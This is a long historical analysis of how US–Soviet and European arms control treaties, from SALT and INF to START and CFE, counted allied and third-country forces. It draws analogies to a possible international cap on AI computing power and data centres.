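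The negotiating record shows that Washington was unsure of its case for counting the Soviet Backfire as a heavy bomber. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative, tried to raise Backfire in 1973, and Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. Just after Vladivostok, Kissinger said that Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber. Senator Jackson's office objected, and Kissinger soon allowed the delegation to include it. The Soviets presented a draft treaty without Backfire in February 1975, and the Americans presented one that included it in March.

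If a one-way flight or refuelling in the air made the Soviet Backfire bomber strategic, the Soviets could demand to count American aircraft on the same basis. Croker reports that the United States avoided discussing refuelling because its own strategic bombers depended on it. It also had about 75 FB-111s, medium-range bombers based at home, which neither side had been counting. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency then disagreed about what Backfire could do. U. Alexis Johnson, who led the American delegation, concluded that his argument was weak.

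Like the United States, the Soviet Union abandoned its own definition when the result was inconvenient. In 1969 it had wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, but now it argued that the Backfire bomber should be excluded because of its intended missions.

In 1975 Kissinger considered leaving 300 Backfires outside the total and matching them against American sea-launched cruise missiles and FB-111s, which would have created a second limit for weapons that did not fit the first. The two governments eventually settled for a written statement, which Brezhnev gave President Carter at the Vienna summit in June 1979. It said that the Soviet Union did not intend to give Backfire intercontinental capability, including by in-flight refuelling. Brezhnev also promised not to increase production and confirmed a rate of 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded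 these commitments as essential to the treaty.

The assurances let the Soviet Union keep Backfire out of its Vladivostok total of 2,400 and gave the United States some protection against a rapid build-up. But the promise about production was weaker than a ceiling, because at 30 a year the Soviet Union could still have added 180 aircraft from 1980 through 1985, or 7.5 percent of that total, without retiring any missiles. The promise about range was also hard to check, since the United States could not easily tell from satellites whether crews were training for longer missions.

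Carter asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries said they would broadly respect its limits anyway, and did so for several years. Neither the non-circumvention clause nor the Backfire statement was ever tested under a treaty in force.

### The START ban on bases abroad

The United States and the Soviet Union took a different approach in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, in which each promised not to base the weapons covered by the treaty outside its national territory. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026, had a similar ban. It let each side keep heavy bombers abroad temporarily if it notified the other, and it did not restrict submar 

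ine patrols or port visits.

The 1972 treaty on missile defences had already barred each side from deploying its systems abroad or transferring them to other states. START's ban on basing strategic offensive weapons abroad removed a problem that no counting rule in SALT had solved. If a state could base its strategic missiles only at home, counting by location and counting by ownership gave the same total. The ban also ruled out permanent foreign bases for missile submarines, such as those at Holy Loch and Rota. American missile submarines had left Rota in 1979 and Holy Loch in 1992, before START entered into force, so the United States gave up little that it still used.

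This became harder to apply when the Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving strategic missiles in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If Russia alone had taken over the Soviet obligations, the missiles in the other three states would have been outside its territory. In a protocol signed at Lisbon in 1992, the four states and the United States agreed to treat the four states' combined territory as the Soviet Union's national territory under the treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

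The ban also applied only to weapons that the treaties already counted. American fighter-bombers in Europe did not meet the definition of a heavy bomber, so the United States could keep them and their nuclear bombs there. In 1991 Moscow gave another separate assurance about Backfire, promising not to give the bomber intercontinental range and to have no more than 300, plus up to 200 in the navy. The old disagreement over the definition of "strategic" had ended mostly on American terms.

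Russia could use the same exclusion. In 2023 it announced that it was moving shorter-range nuclear weapons to Belarus, and Russian officials compared this to the American bombs in Western Europe. New START's ban on foreign bases prohibited neither deployment.

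## British, French and West German forces in US–Soviet missile talks

The aircraft disputed in SALT belonged to one of the negotiating governments, but Britain and France had nuclear missiles of their own and took no part in the US–Soviet talks. Because these missiles went uncounted, Moscow repeatedly asked for a higher limit for itself or a lower one for the United States as compensation. West Germany was a harder case because it owned missiles whose warheads belonged to the United States. A compute cap between the United States and China would raise similar questions about data centres in Japan or Britain if those countries did not sign it.

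Britain had four submarines, each with 16 American-built Polaris missiles carrying British warheads. It committed them to NATO but reserved the right to use them on its own in an extreme emergency. France built its own missiles and had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. France therefore had a stronger claim to independence than Britain, although both remained in the alliance.

### The Soviet statement of May 1972

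When SALT began in 1969, Soviet negotiators seemed more worried about China than about Britain or France, according to *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces* (Schroeder, 1987), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis. But they also feared that the United States, which had already sold Polaris missiles to Britain, would get around a limit by giving weapons to its allies, so they asked for a ban on weapons transfers. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, refused to prejudice the interests of allies, and the Soviets eventually stopped pressing him.

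They returned to the subject when the two sides agreed to freeze submarine missiles. On 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov made a unilateral statement, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces. During the freeze, he said, the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left for the allies:

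50 − 41 = 9 submarines
800 − 656 = 144 launchers

Britain had four missile submarines and France planned five, with 16 launchers each. The Soviet Union claimed the right to add one submarine for each that the allies added beyond those in service or under construction. A fifth British submarine could therefore have raised the Soviet ceiling from 62 submarines to 63, although Britain was not a party to the US–Soviet agreement.

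Semenov was in effect claiming a combined limit for NATO, but the agreement set limits by country. If the United States had reached its ceiling of 44 submarines and 710 launchers, the allies' nine submarines would have brought the total to 53 submarines and 854 launchers, more than his statement allowed.

Smith replied on 24 May that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. A unilateral statement doesn't bind a party that has rejected it, so the United States had accepted no limit on British or French submarines. If the Soviet Union had built a 63rd submarine and cited Semenov's statement as justification, Washington could have called the submarine a violation.

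The two governments could also explain the higher Soviet ceiling differently. Semenov called it partial compensation for the West's advantages in submarines, while Smith denied that Moscow was owed compensation. Schroeder cites one analyst, Eric Grove, who thinks the Americans tacitly accepted the higher ceiling partly to meet Soviet concerns about allied submarines, but she notes that other scholars disagree. The agreement doesn't mention British or French forces.

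### Andropov's offer to match Britain and France

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the continental United States. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983, and to negotiate in the meantime. The resulting talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began in 1981. President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment and the Soviet Union would scrap all its intermediate-range missiles.

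Moscow proposed instead that each side reduce to 300 missiles and aircraft, with British and French forces included in NATO's 300. The Soviets counted those forces at 255, which would have left the United States only 45.

Yuri Andropov, who had become Soviet leader the month before, made a new offer in a speech on 21 December 1982. He proposed to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, "and not a single one more" (Andropov, 1983, in *Sixtieth Anniversary of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). If they later reduced their forces, he would reduce his by the same number.

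Time's *Diplomacy* gives 64 missiles for Britain and 98 for France, of which 80 were on submarines and 18 on land. The total of 162 was therefore the 144 submarine launchers of 1972 plus the 18 French missiles on land. Schroeder reports that Andropov later offered to destroy the 81 SS-20s above 162, which implies that the Soviet Union had 243 in range of Europe.

| Proposal | United States | Britain and France | Soviet Union |
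|---|---|---|---|
| Zero option (missiles) | 0 | 162 | 0 |
| Soviet ceiling of 300 (missiles and aircraft) | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Andropov's offer of December 1982 (missiles) | 0 | 162 | 162 |

Andropov's offer would have left the Soviet Union with 162 missiles and the United States with none, which was equal only if British and French missiles counted. If they did, the zero option would have given NATO a lead of 162.

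The sides also disagreed about whether to count missiles or warheads. With three warheads each, 162 SS-20s would have carried 486. In May 1983 Andropov offered to match British and French warheads instead of missiles, which by Schroeder's account would have meant 17 fewer SS-20s, or 145 missiles with 435 warheads. But if each British missile had three warheads and each French missile had one, the two countries had only 290, so the Soviet estimate of their warheads looks high.

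Counting warheads would also have let the Soviet force grow. Britain was planning to replace Polaris with the American Trident missile, which would give it up to 512 warheads. France was developing a submarine missile with six. If it had put six on each of its 80 submarine missiles and left the other 18 as they were, the total would have been:

512 + 480 + 18 = 1,010 warheads, or about 337 SS-20s

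The Soviet Union could then have had nearly 100 more SS-20s than in 1983, because of decisions made in London and Paris. A compute quota that compensated China for Japanese data centres would have the same weakness, since China's quota would rise whenever a Japanese company built another one.

### Why the three Western governments refused

Even before Andropov's speech, the White House objected that the proposed ceiling of 300 would preserve a Soviet monopoly over the United States in longer-range INF missiles (Speakes 1982, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on United States-Soviet Union Negotiations*). Reagan later made any agreement conditional on Moscow receiving no compensation for British and French weapons.

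The American position depended on the purpose of the allied missiles. West Germany and Italy had no nuclear weapons and relied on the United States to deter an attack. British and French missiles existed mainly to protect their own countries, and it was doubtful whether either country would risk its own destruction to defend Hamburg. Lord Belstead, a British minister, pointed out that the remaining SS-20s could still be aimed at every country in Western Europe (Hansard, *HL Deb 22 December 1982 vol 437 cc1065-9*, 1982).

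Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, gave the House of Commons more formal reasons. He said that the talks were about parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that both sides had excluded submarine missiles. He also described Polaris as essentially strategic, meaning it belonged in the separate talks on long-range weapons. These arguments covered the British force, but the exclusion of submarine missiles did not apply to France's 18 land-based missiles.

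Denis Healey, the opposition's foreign affairs spokesman, asked how the government could plan to spend £10 billion on Trident to influence Soviet policy and still expect Moscow to ignore the missiles. His exchange with Pym is in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 December 1982 vol 34 cc931-3* (1982).

President Mitterrand said it was "useless to dream" that France would make even the slightest cut, Time's *Communists* reports. France would consider joining arms control talks only after the two largest powers had drastically cut their arsenals and limited their missile defences. It also wanted progress on conventional forces and on chemical and biological weapons. These conditions were demanding, but small forces have less room for cuts, because a country with four missile submarines can't give up many before it risks having none at sea.

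Zubenko (2025) writes in *Beyond the Bilateral*, a report from the PIR Center in Moscow, that a common ceiling with the United States could have made Britain and France more dependent on American war plans. Moscow also wanted both countries to end their nuclear cooperation with Washington, which Britain in particular could hardly do without.

Washington's support was less firm in private than in public. In July 1986, Reagan administration officials drafted an arms control plan that mentioned eliminating British, French and Chinese ballistic missiles. After Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, expressed concern, they removed that part before sending the plan to Moscow. Staying out of the talks didn't guarantee that the United States and the Soviet Union would leave an ally's weapons alone.

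### The Soviet case for counting allies

Andropov explained the Soviet view in an interview with the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*. The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations circulated the interview there in *Letter dated 27 April 1983 from the Permanent Representative* (Troyanovsky, 1983). Andropov asked why, if Britain and France had a right to a deterrent, the Soviet Union should not have one of the same size. He also doubted that their forces were independent, because both countries belonged to NATO and aimed their missiles at the Soviet Union, and the French government supported the deployment of new American missiles.

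Soviet officials called the principle behind this "equal security". It extended their reasoning about American aircraft in Europe to weapons that America's allies owned. NATO governments gave the principle some support by stressing their unity when it suited them. Schroeder notes that Soviet writers quoted Pym himself describing Britain's deterrent as an integral part of NATO's forces.

However, the principle is too permissive, because a state that may match all its possible enemies combined will be stronger than any one of them. Against four rivals with 100 missiles each, the Soviet Union would have been entitled to 400. Schroeder objects that NATO would have had to accept less security because of the Soviet Union's quarrels with other countries, such as China.

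Moscow also changed how it classified British and French missiles. Until 1980 it called them strategic because they could reach Soviet territory, but in the INF talks it called them medium-range weapons that belonged in the European balance. Schroeder thinks this let Moscow ask for compensation in whichever talks were under way. If it had received compensation in both sets of talks, the same 162 missiles would have counted twice.

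In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, tried to avoid the question of whether to count British and French missiles. During a walk in the woods near Geneva, they worked out a package that would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would have been limited to slow cruise missiles, four to a launcher, and the Soviet Union to SS-20s. Soviet leaders could have treated their monopoly on fast ballistic missiles as compensation for the British and French ones, and Western governments could have denied that it was. Both governments rejected the package.

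In November 1983 the same two men discussed equal cuts of 572 warheads, which would have left the allied forces for later talks. Each later said the other had proposed them. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November, as the first American missiles were arriving in Europe.

### Why Gorbachev dropped the demand

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. That October he proposed direct negotiations with Britain and France. In January 1986 he asked them to freeze their forces and asked Washington not to transfer Trident to Britain. At his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he was willing to leave British and French forces out of an INF agreement. The Press' *Soviets still hope for N-arms accord* (1986) reported a few days later that a Soviet negotiator was on his way to London to explain the change.

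The summit failed over American plans for missile defence because Gorbachev had made all other agreements conditional on resolving that issue. On 28 February 1987 he separated the INF missiles from the rest of his package and offered an immediate agreement without compensation for the allied forces.

Soviet records give a fairly good idea of Gorbachev's reasons. Before Reykjavik, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev had urged him to surprise Reagan with bold proposals and leave British and French forces aside, according to an account published by the Hoover Institution. On 25 February 1987, another adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, sent him a long memorandum in favor of separating the INF missiles. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls it the most powerful argument for doing so.

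The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, discussed the matter the next day. Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov reminded his colleagues of the French and British missiles. Gorbachev answered that Sokolov was losing the political perspective and said, "There will be no war with Britain or France." The notes of the meeting are also in the National Security Archive's collection.

By then Moscow was more worried about the new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) reports that these could reach Soviet targets within 5 to 8 minutes by Soviet estimates, or 15 to 20 by NATO's. Gorbachev's proposal would remove them. Insisting on compensation would probably have kept them in place without removing any British or French missiles.

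Zubenko argues that Moscow had often used the allied forces as a bargaining tool and hardly expected to limit them. This would explain why it reclassified them so easily and dropped the demand so quickly. But Sokolov raised the missiles in a private meeting, with no Western negotiators present, so at least some military leaders seem to have taken them seriously. Gorbachev's different view of the threat and his wish to remove the Pershing IIs probably explain more of Moscow's shift than bargaining tactics do.

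The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Savranskaya and Blanton (2021) point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet military lost some of its newest weapons, especially the shorter-range Oka missile. Britain and France kept all their forces, but Moscow had not permanently dropped its claim. Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, had said in March 1987 that London and Paris would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

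### The West German Pershing 1a missiles

In 1987 the West German air force had 72 Pershing 1a missiles, an older type with a range of about 740 km. West Germany owned the missiles and launchers, and the United States owned the nuclear warheads, which American soldiers guarded. Neither country could have launched a nuclear strike with these missiles without the other.

The West German missiles became a problem when the negotiators extended the ban to ranges between 500 and 1,000 km. American negotiators replied, as they had about British and French forces, that the talks were bilateral and the missiles belonged to a third country. They also considered the supply of warheads part of established cooperation within NATO.

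Moscow had a better case over the West German missiles than over Polaris. The missiles were of little military use without their American warheads, and West Germany had promised not to acquire its own nuclear weapons. A treaty covering only missiles that the two parties owned would have left 72 American warheads in Europe on missiles of a banned range. Such a treaty might also have encouraged Washington to transfer other missiles to allies while keeping the warheads.

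By August 1987 this was one of the last major obstacles to the treaty. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had wanted to keep the missiles, and his coalition was divided over them. On 26 August he declared that West Germany would dismantle them without replacement once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated their own missiles. His conditions were that the treaty enter into force with agreed verification and that both countries keep to the timetable for destroying their missiles.

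Schroeder speculates that Kohl acted partly because he feared being blamed for blocking an agreement and then pressured to give way, a fear the British and French governments shared. The missiles were also old, so he gave up less than he would have with the same number of newer ones.

Kohl's declaration allowed West Germany to limit its own weapons without joining the treaty, and allowed the United States to maintain that it had not negotiated about an ally's property. Moscow still needed a commitment on the warheads, because they belonged to the United States, which was a party to the treaty. The negotiators put this commitment in a protocol on elimination procedures, in wording that mentioned neither West Germany nor the Pershing 1a.

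The protocol covered re-entry vehicles, the front sections of missiles that carry the warheads. If a party unilaterally decided to release any of them from "existing programs of cooperation", it had to bring them home and destroy them in the last 15 days of the treaty's three-year elimination period. For the United States, this meant the second half of May 1991, after it and the Soviet Union had destroyed their own missiles.

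| Part of the Pershing 1a | Owner | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and launchers | West Germany | Kohl's declaration |
| Re-entry vehicles | United States | The treaty's elimination protocol |
| Nuclear explosive devices inside them | United States | No duty to destroy them |

The last row reflects a general treaty rule that let either party remove the nuclear device and guidance equipment before destroying a missile. So although the United States had to withdraw the warheads from West Germany and destroy their casings, it could keep the nuclear material.

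Negotiators could treat an allied data centre in a similar way. If a British company owned a large site that depended on American chips, Britain could promise to limit the site, and the United States could promise in the treaty not to supply it with more chips. China would then have a binding American promise about future deliveries, but only a British declaration about the chips already there. Kohl faced strong pressure to keep his word because the treaty he had made possible was popular in West Germany. It might be harder to hold a government to such a promise if it saw its data centres as an economic asset.

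### The START transfer ban and Britain's Trident missiles

The START treaties again addressed the Soviet worry of 1969 that the United States could get around a limit by arming its allies. SALT II had only a general clause against circumvention. In an agreed statement to START in 1991, the two governments promised not to transfer to other states the strategic weapons that the treaty limited. New START put the same ban in its main text in 2010.

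Both treaties exempted patterns of cooperation that existed at signing, including the obligations those patterns involved. In practice, this protected American help for Britain. The United States had agreed in 1982 to sell Britain the Trident II missile, but the first British submarine to carry it did not go on patrol until 1994. Without the exemption, a ban would have stopped the sale before it was complete and left Britain with new submarines but no missiles for them.

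British Trident missiles come from a stock in the state of Georgia that the British and American navies share. Under New START, a missile from this stock counted toward the American limit if it was deployed on an American submarine, but toward no limit if it was deployed on a British one. Britain's four submarines have room for 64 missiles, equal to about 9 percent of the 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers that New START allowed each party.

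The exemption set no limit on quantity. This caused little trouble, because the number of British submarines set a practical limit and Britain couldn't add a submarine without years of visible construction. The transfer ban still stopped Washington from selling Trident to a new customer such as Japan. It also barred Moscow from giving its intercontinental missiles to China.

A similar exemption would be riskier for AI chips. Suppose American companies were supplying 200,000 H100 equivalents a year to British data centres when a compute treaty was signed. If they later supplied 2 million a year, Washington could describe this as existing cooperation that had grown with the market, while Beijing could call it a way around the American quota. The negotiators could avoid the dispute by writing an annual limit into the exemption.

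### British, French and Chinese forces after New START

As the two largest arsenals shrank, the uncounted forces became relatively more important. In 2013 President Obama proposed cutting deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, from New START's limit of 1,550 to about 1,030. Britain and France together have roughly 400 deployed warheads, about a quarter of the New START limit and almost two-fifths of the proposed one. Russia did not take up the offer. Zubenko reports that Russian officials linked further cuts to wider security concerns, including the arsenals of other nuclear states such as Britain and France.

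Russia repeated the demand after it and the United States met New START's limits in 2018, and again when it suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor appears to be in force. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead.

Russia and the United States want different countries included. According to Zubenko, Russia believes that further cuts would weaken its deterrent unless they also covered Britain and France. The United States wants to include China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in February 2026 that real arms control was impossible without China. China has long replied that the two largest nuclear powers should make deep cuts first, and France made a similar argument in the 1980s.

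President Carter tried to trade these demands against each other in 1979. At a banquet in Vienna, he offered to be responsible for Britain and France in the next round of talks if Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, would be responsible for China. Carter recalled in his memoirs that Gromyko threw up his hands in mock horror.

Compensation couldn't satisfy both sides either. Public estimates for early 2025 put the stockpiles at about 225 warheads for Britain, 290 for France and 600 for China. If Russia wanted to match the three Western powers combined, and the United States applied the same principle to Russia and China, the limits would have to meet two conditions:

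Russia = United States + 515
United States = Russia + 600

No pair of limits can satisfy both sides if each demands a total equal to that of the other side and its partners combined. The United States has not formally demanded a total equal to those of Russia and China combined, but in 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress advised planning to deter both at once. If a similar rule applied to computing power, China could ask for compensation for Japanese data centres and the United States for Russian ones, and no pair of quotas would satisfy both.

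Separate limits for all five countries would avoid this contradiction, but Britain, France and China would each have to accept one. Zubenko sees little chance that Britain and France will do so soon. They are more interested in measures to reduce the risk of war and, in the longer term, in limits on conventional weapons. In July 2025 the two countries declared that their nuclear forces remained independent but could be coordinated. Russia can cite this as a reason to count the two forces together, though it doesn't show that either country would let Washington direct its forces.

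## Limits on groups of states: the British Empire's fleet and conventional forces in Europe

Allies have sometimes accepted a shared limit, although Britain and France would not let Moscow count their missiles in an American total. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five powers. Once they had replaced their older ships, the British Empire and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) has separate signatures for Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India, but their ships all counted toward the Empire's single quota.

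The ships that the Empire had to scrap included HMAS Australia, the eight-year-old flagship of the Australian navy. The Australians sank it off Sydney in 1924. It made no difference to Japan or the United States which part of the Empire gave up a ship. The treaty also barred the five powers from giving or selling warships to any foreign navy, so none of them could keep its surplus ships with an ally.

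In 1935 Germany promised Britain that its fleet would never exceed 35 percent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's members, according to WW2DB's *No. 24*, a transcription of a British memorandum. If Australia built a 10,000-ton cruiser, Germany could therefore build another 3,500 tons, although Australia had no part in the agreement. Germany denounced the agreement in April 1939. Andropov's later offer to match British and French missiles also tied one state's limit to the forces of states outside the agreement.

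### Equal limits for two alliances

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) used pooled counting on a much larger scale. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990 to make a surprise attack in Europe much harder. The text is in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

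The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set the same limits for both alliances in the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and a lower limit for each state.

| Equipment | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
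| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The limit for one state was meant to stop any country from holding more than about a third of all the equipment in the zone, and in practice it applied to the Soviet Union. It meant that at least 6,700 of the Warsaw Pact's 20,000 tanks had to belong to other members, when the Soviet Union could otherwise have made its allies disarm and kept them all. A one-third rule would be hard to include in a cap on computing power, because American companies already own far more than a third of the world's capacity.

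An overall limit would still have let either alliance mass its tanks along the line between them. The negotiators therefore drew smaller areas inside the zone and limited the tanks in active units there. In the innermost area, made up of Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, each alliance could have 7,500. A larger area that also included Britain, France, Italy, Denmark and the westernmost Soviet military districts had a limit of 10,300. On the northern and southern flanks, from Norway to the Caucasus, the limit was 4,700. A data centre's location within an alliance matters much less, because its owner can use it from another continent.

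The treaty defined a tank as a tracked armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. An old Soviet T-55 and a new German Leopard 2 each counted as one tank, so an army could become much stronger without using more of its limit. A cap on the number of chips would have the same weakness. Setting the cap in a unit such as total processing performance (TPP) would reduce it.

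Under the treaty, all equipment of these types in the zone counted, with a few exceptions. Tanks did not count if they were still in the factory, in a museum, in a research programme or on their way to a foreign buyer. Tanks crossing the zone also did not count if they left within seven days.

### Foreign tanks and the division among allies

A tank's location determined whether it counted, and its ownership determined whose share it counted toward. An American tank in Germany counted toward NATO's limit of 20,000 and the American share of that limit, but not Germany's share, while the same tank in Texas didn't count. NATO's limit on combat aircraft included the F-111s in England, which SALT had left out. A state could station forces in another country only if the host agreed.

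The treaty left the members of each alliance to decide among themselves how many tanks each state could have. At signature, each state notified all the others of its own maximum, and the maximums within an alliance could not add up to more than the alliance's limit. Each state alone was then responsible for keeping to its maximum. If NATO exceeded its shared limit, with 20,100 tanks for example, the other side could look up which member had exceeded its maximum.

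The allies could also redistribute their shares later. If Belgium lowered its declared maximum by 100 tanks, Germany could raise its own by 100 after giving 90 days' notice, and the Soviet Union could not veto the change. Scrapping 100 tanks without lowering the maximum gave no other ally the right to more. An alliance with a pooled limit on computing power could use the same procedure to transfer unused allowance to a member whose companies wanted to build.

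Inspectors could visit military sites to check the declared numbers, and governments could also use their satellites. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and other threats, notes that the treaty prohibited concealment that would impede satellite monitoring. Disputes went to the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the parties that met in Vienna and could not overrule any of them.

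### Soviet tanks beyond the Urals

A state with more equipment than its new maximum had to destroy the excess or convert it to civilian use. The treaty based this excess on the state's holdings in the zone at signature or at entry into force, whichever were higher. Moving tanks out of Europe after the signing therefore did not reduce the number a state had to destroy.

Moving tanks out of Europe before the signing reduced the number a state had to destroy. Suppose a state had 20,000 tanks in Europe and accepted a maximum of 13,150 there. If it left them all in place until the signing, it would have to destroy 6,850. If it first moved 5,000 to Asia, it would have to destroy only 1,850 and would keep 18,150 across the two continents.

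In the two years or so before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles beyond the Urals. This broke no rule, since the treaty did not yet exist and Siberia was never going to be part of the zone. It also partly served the treaty's purpose, because a tank in Siberia can't take part in a surprise attack on Germany. But Western governments had expected the treaty to require the destruction of much of this equipment, and the Soviet Union could bring it back by train.

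The two sides settled the matter on 14 June 1991. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. The 6,000 tanks equalled almost half the number it could keep in Europe. The pledge was political, separate from the treaty, and covered only part of the equipment the Soviet Union had moved.

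A government that expected a compute cap could likewise ship chips to a country outside the agreement before anyone counted them. It would not need territory of its own outside the area covered, as the Soviet Union had in Siberia, and it could keep using the chips over the internet. Negotiators could make this less attractive by basing each state's starting figure on sales records from before the talks began.

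### Army divisions that became part of the navy

The other dispute concerned equipment that had stayed in Europe. Shortly before the signing, the Soviet Union transferred army units, including whole divisions, to its coastal defence forces and naval infantry. It then argued that these units' equipment did not count, because the governments had agreed at the outset to leave naval forces out of the talks.

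| Soviet forces | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Total | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |

The Soviet maximum for tanks was 13,150. If the 933 had stayed outside the count, the real number could have been

13,150 + 933 = 14,083

This is 783 more than the treaty allowed any one state.

The other 21 parties had the better argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains that the counting rules covered all equipment of the listed types, whatever organisation a state had assigned it to, unless a specific exception applied. There was no exception for tanks on the coast. The Soviet reading would also have let any government reduce its counted total by moving units to a different ministry or service.

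In a legally binding statement on 14 June 1991, Moscow promised to keep the rest of its forces below the Soviet maximums by the amount of equipment the naval units had. If those units kept all 933 tanks, the rest of the Soviet forces in the zone could have only 12,217. Moscow also promised to eliminate another 933 tanks and 1,080 artillery pieces, half of them in Europe. It described all this as an obligation "outside the framework of the Treaty", so it could concede the numbers without admitting that the naval units' tanks had counted under the treaty. West Germany had used a separate declaration in a similar way four years earlier, when it gave up its Pershing 1a missiles.

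The treaty exempted some equipment held by particular organisations, but it generally limited the size of these exemptions. States could leave out armoured vehicles that belonged to internal security forces, such as border troops. To stop governments from hiding army equipment there, any infantry fighting vehicles above 1,000 in these forces counted. The treaty also left out land-based naval combat aircraft, but in a separate political declaration the parties promised that no state would have more than 400 of them and neither alliance more than 430.

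A compute cap would probably need similar limits on its exemptions. If military or scientific computing did not count, a government could transfer a commercial data centre to its defence ministry or a university. BIS's exception for recommender systems has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

### Soviet equipment in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in the late summer of 1991, while Soviet forces were still there. In October, the parties agreed that the three countries were outside the treaty's zone. Under the ordinary rules, every Soviet tank there would have stopped being counted, even if it stayed where it was.

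To prevent this, the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement that its equipment in the Baltic states would still count as Soviet, including when it calculated how much to destroy. The other parties accepted this but recorded that it would not set a precedent. They also acknowledged that inspectors would need permission from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had no obligations under the treaty.

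This is the treaty's closest parallel to a data centre in a country that hasn't signed a compute cap. The owner's government can agree to count the site in its own total without the host's signature. But it can't give inspectors the right to enter the host country, so the host can still prevent them from checking the number.

### Two groups without two alliances

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty had entered into force, and the Soviet Union followed in December. Eight of its successor states had territory in the zone. In May 1992 they met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet allowance among themselves, as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023) reports. The arithmetic of that division lasted a long time. In the ceilings that the parties agreed on seven years later, the eight states' tanks still added up to the old Soviet maximum:

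6,350 (Russia) + 4,080 (Ukraine) + 1,800 (Belarus) + 3 × 220 (Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia) + 210 (Moldova) + 50 (Kazakhstan) = 13,150

The treaty had defined its two groups by alliance membership. At a conference in Oslo in June 1992, the parties noted that the Warsaw Pact's founding treaty was no longer in force and that some members of the eastern group had never signed it. They kept the group anyway and defined it by a list of countries that included Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other.

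This preserved the numbers, and the treaty entered into force that year. But equal limits for two groups made sense only if the members of each would fight on the same side. Poland and Russia now shared a limit of 20,000 tanks, although neither would have relied on the other's tanks. If the eastern group had no room left under its limit and Poland wanted a higher maximum, another member had to accept a lower one.

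The mismatch grew when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. The treaty still listed all six in the eastern group. The national tank ceilings in the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), the OSCE being the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, show how far the groups had drifted from the alliances:

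| How the countries are grouped | NATO or western group | All others |
|---|---|---|
| By the treaty's lists | 15,574 | 20,000 |
| By NATO membership at the end of 1999 | 19,096 | 16,478 |
| By NATO membership in 2004 | 22,424 | 13,150 |

By 2004 the NATO members' ceilings added up to more than the 20,000 that the original treaty had allowed one alliance, though nobody had raised a ceiling. Russia had lost its allies and most of the other Soviet republics, but the country lists still showed two groups.

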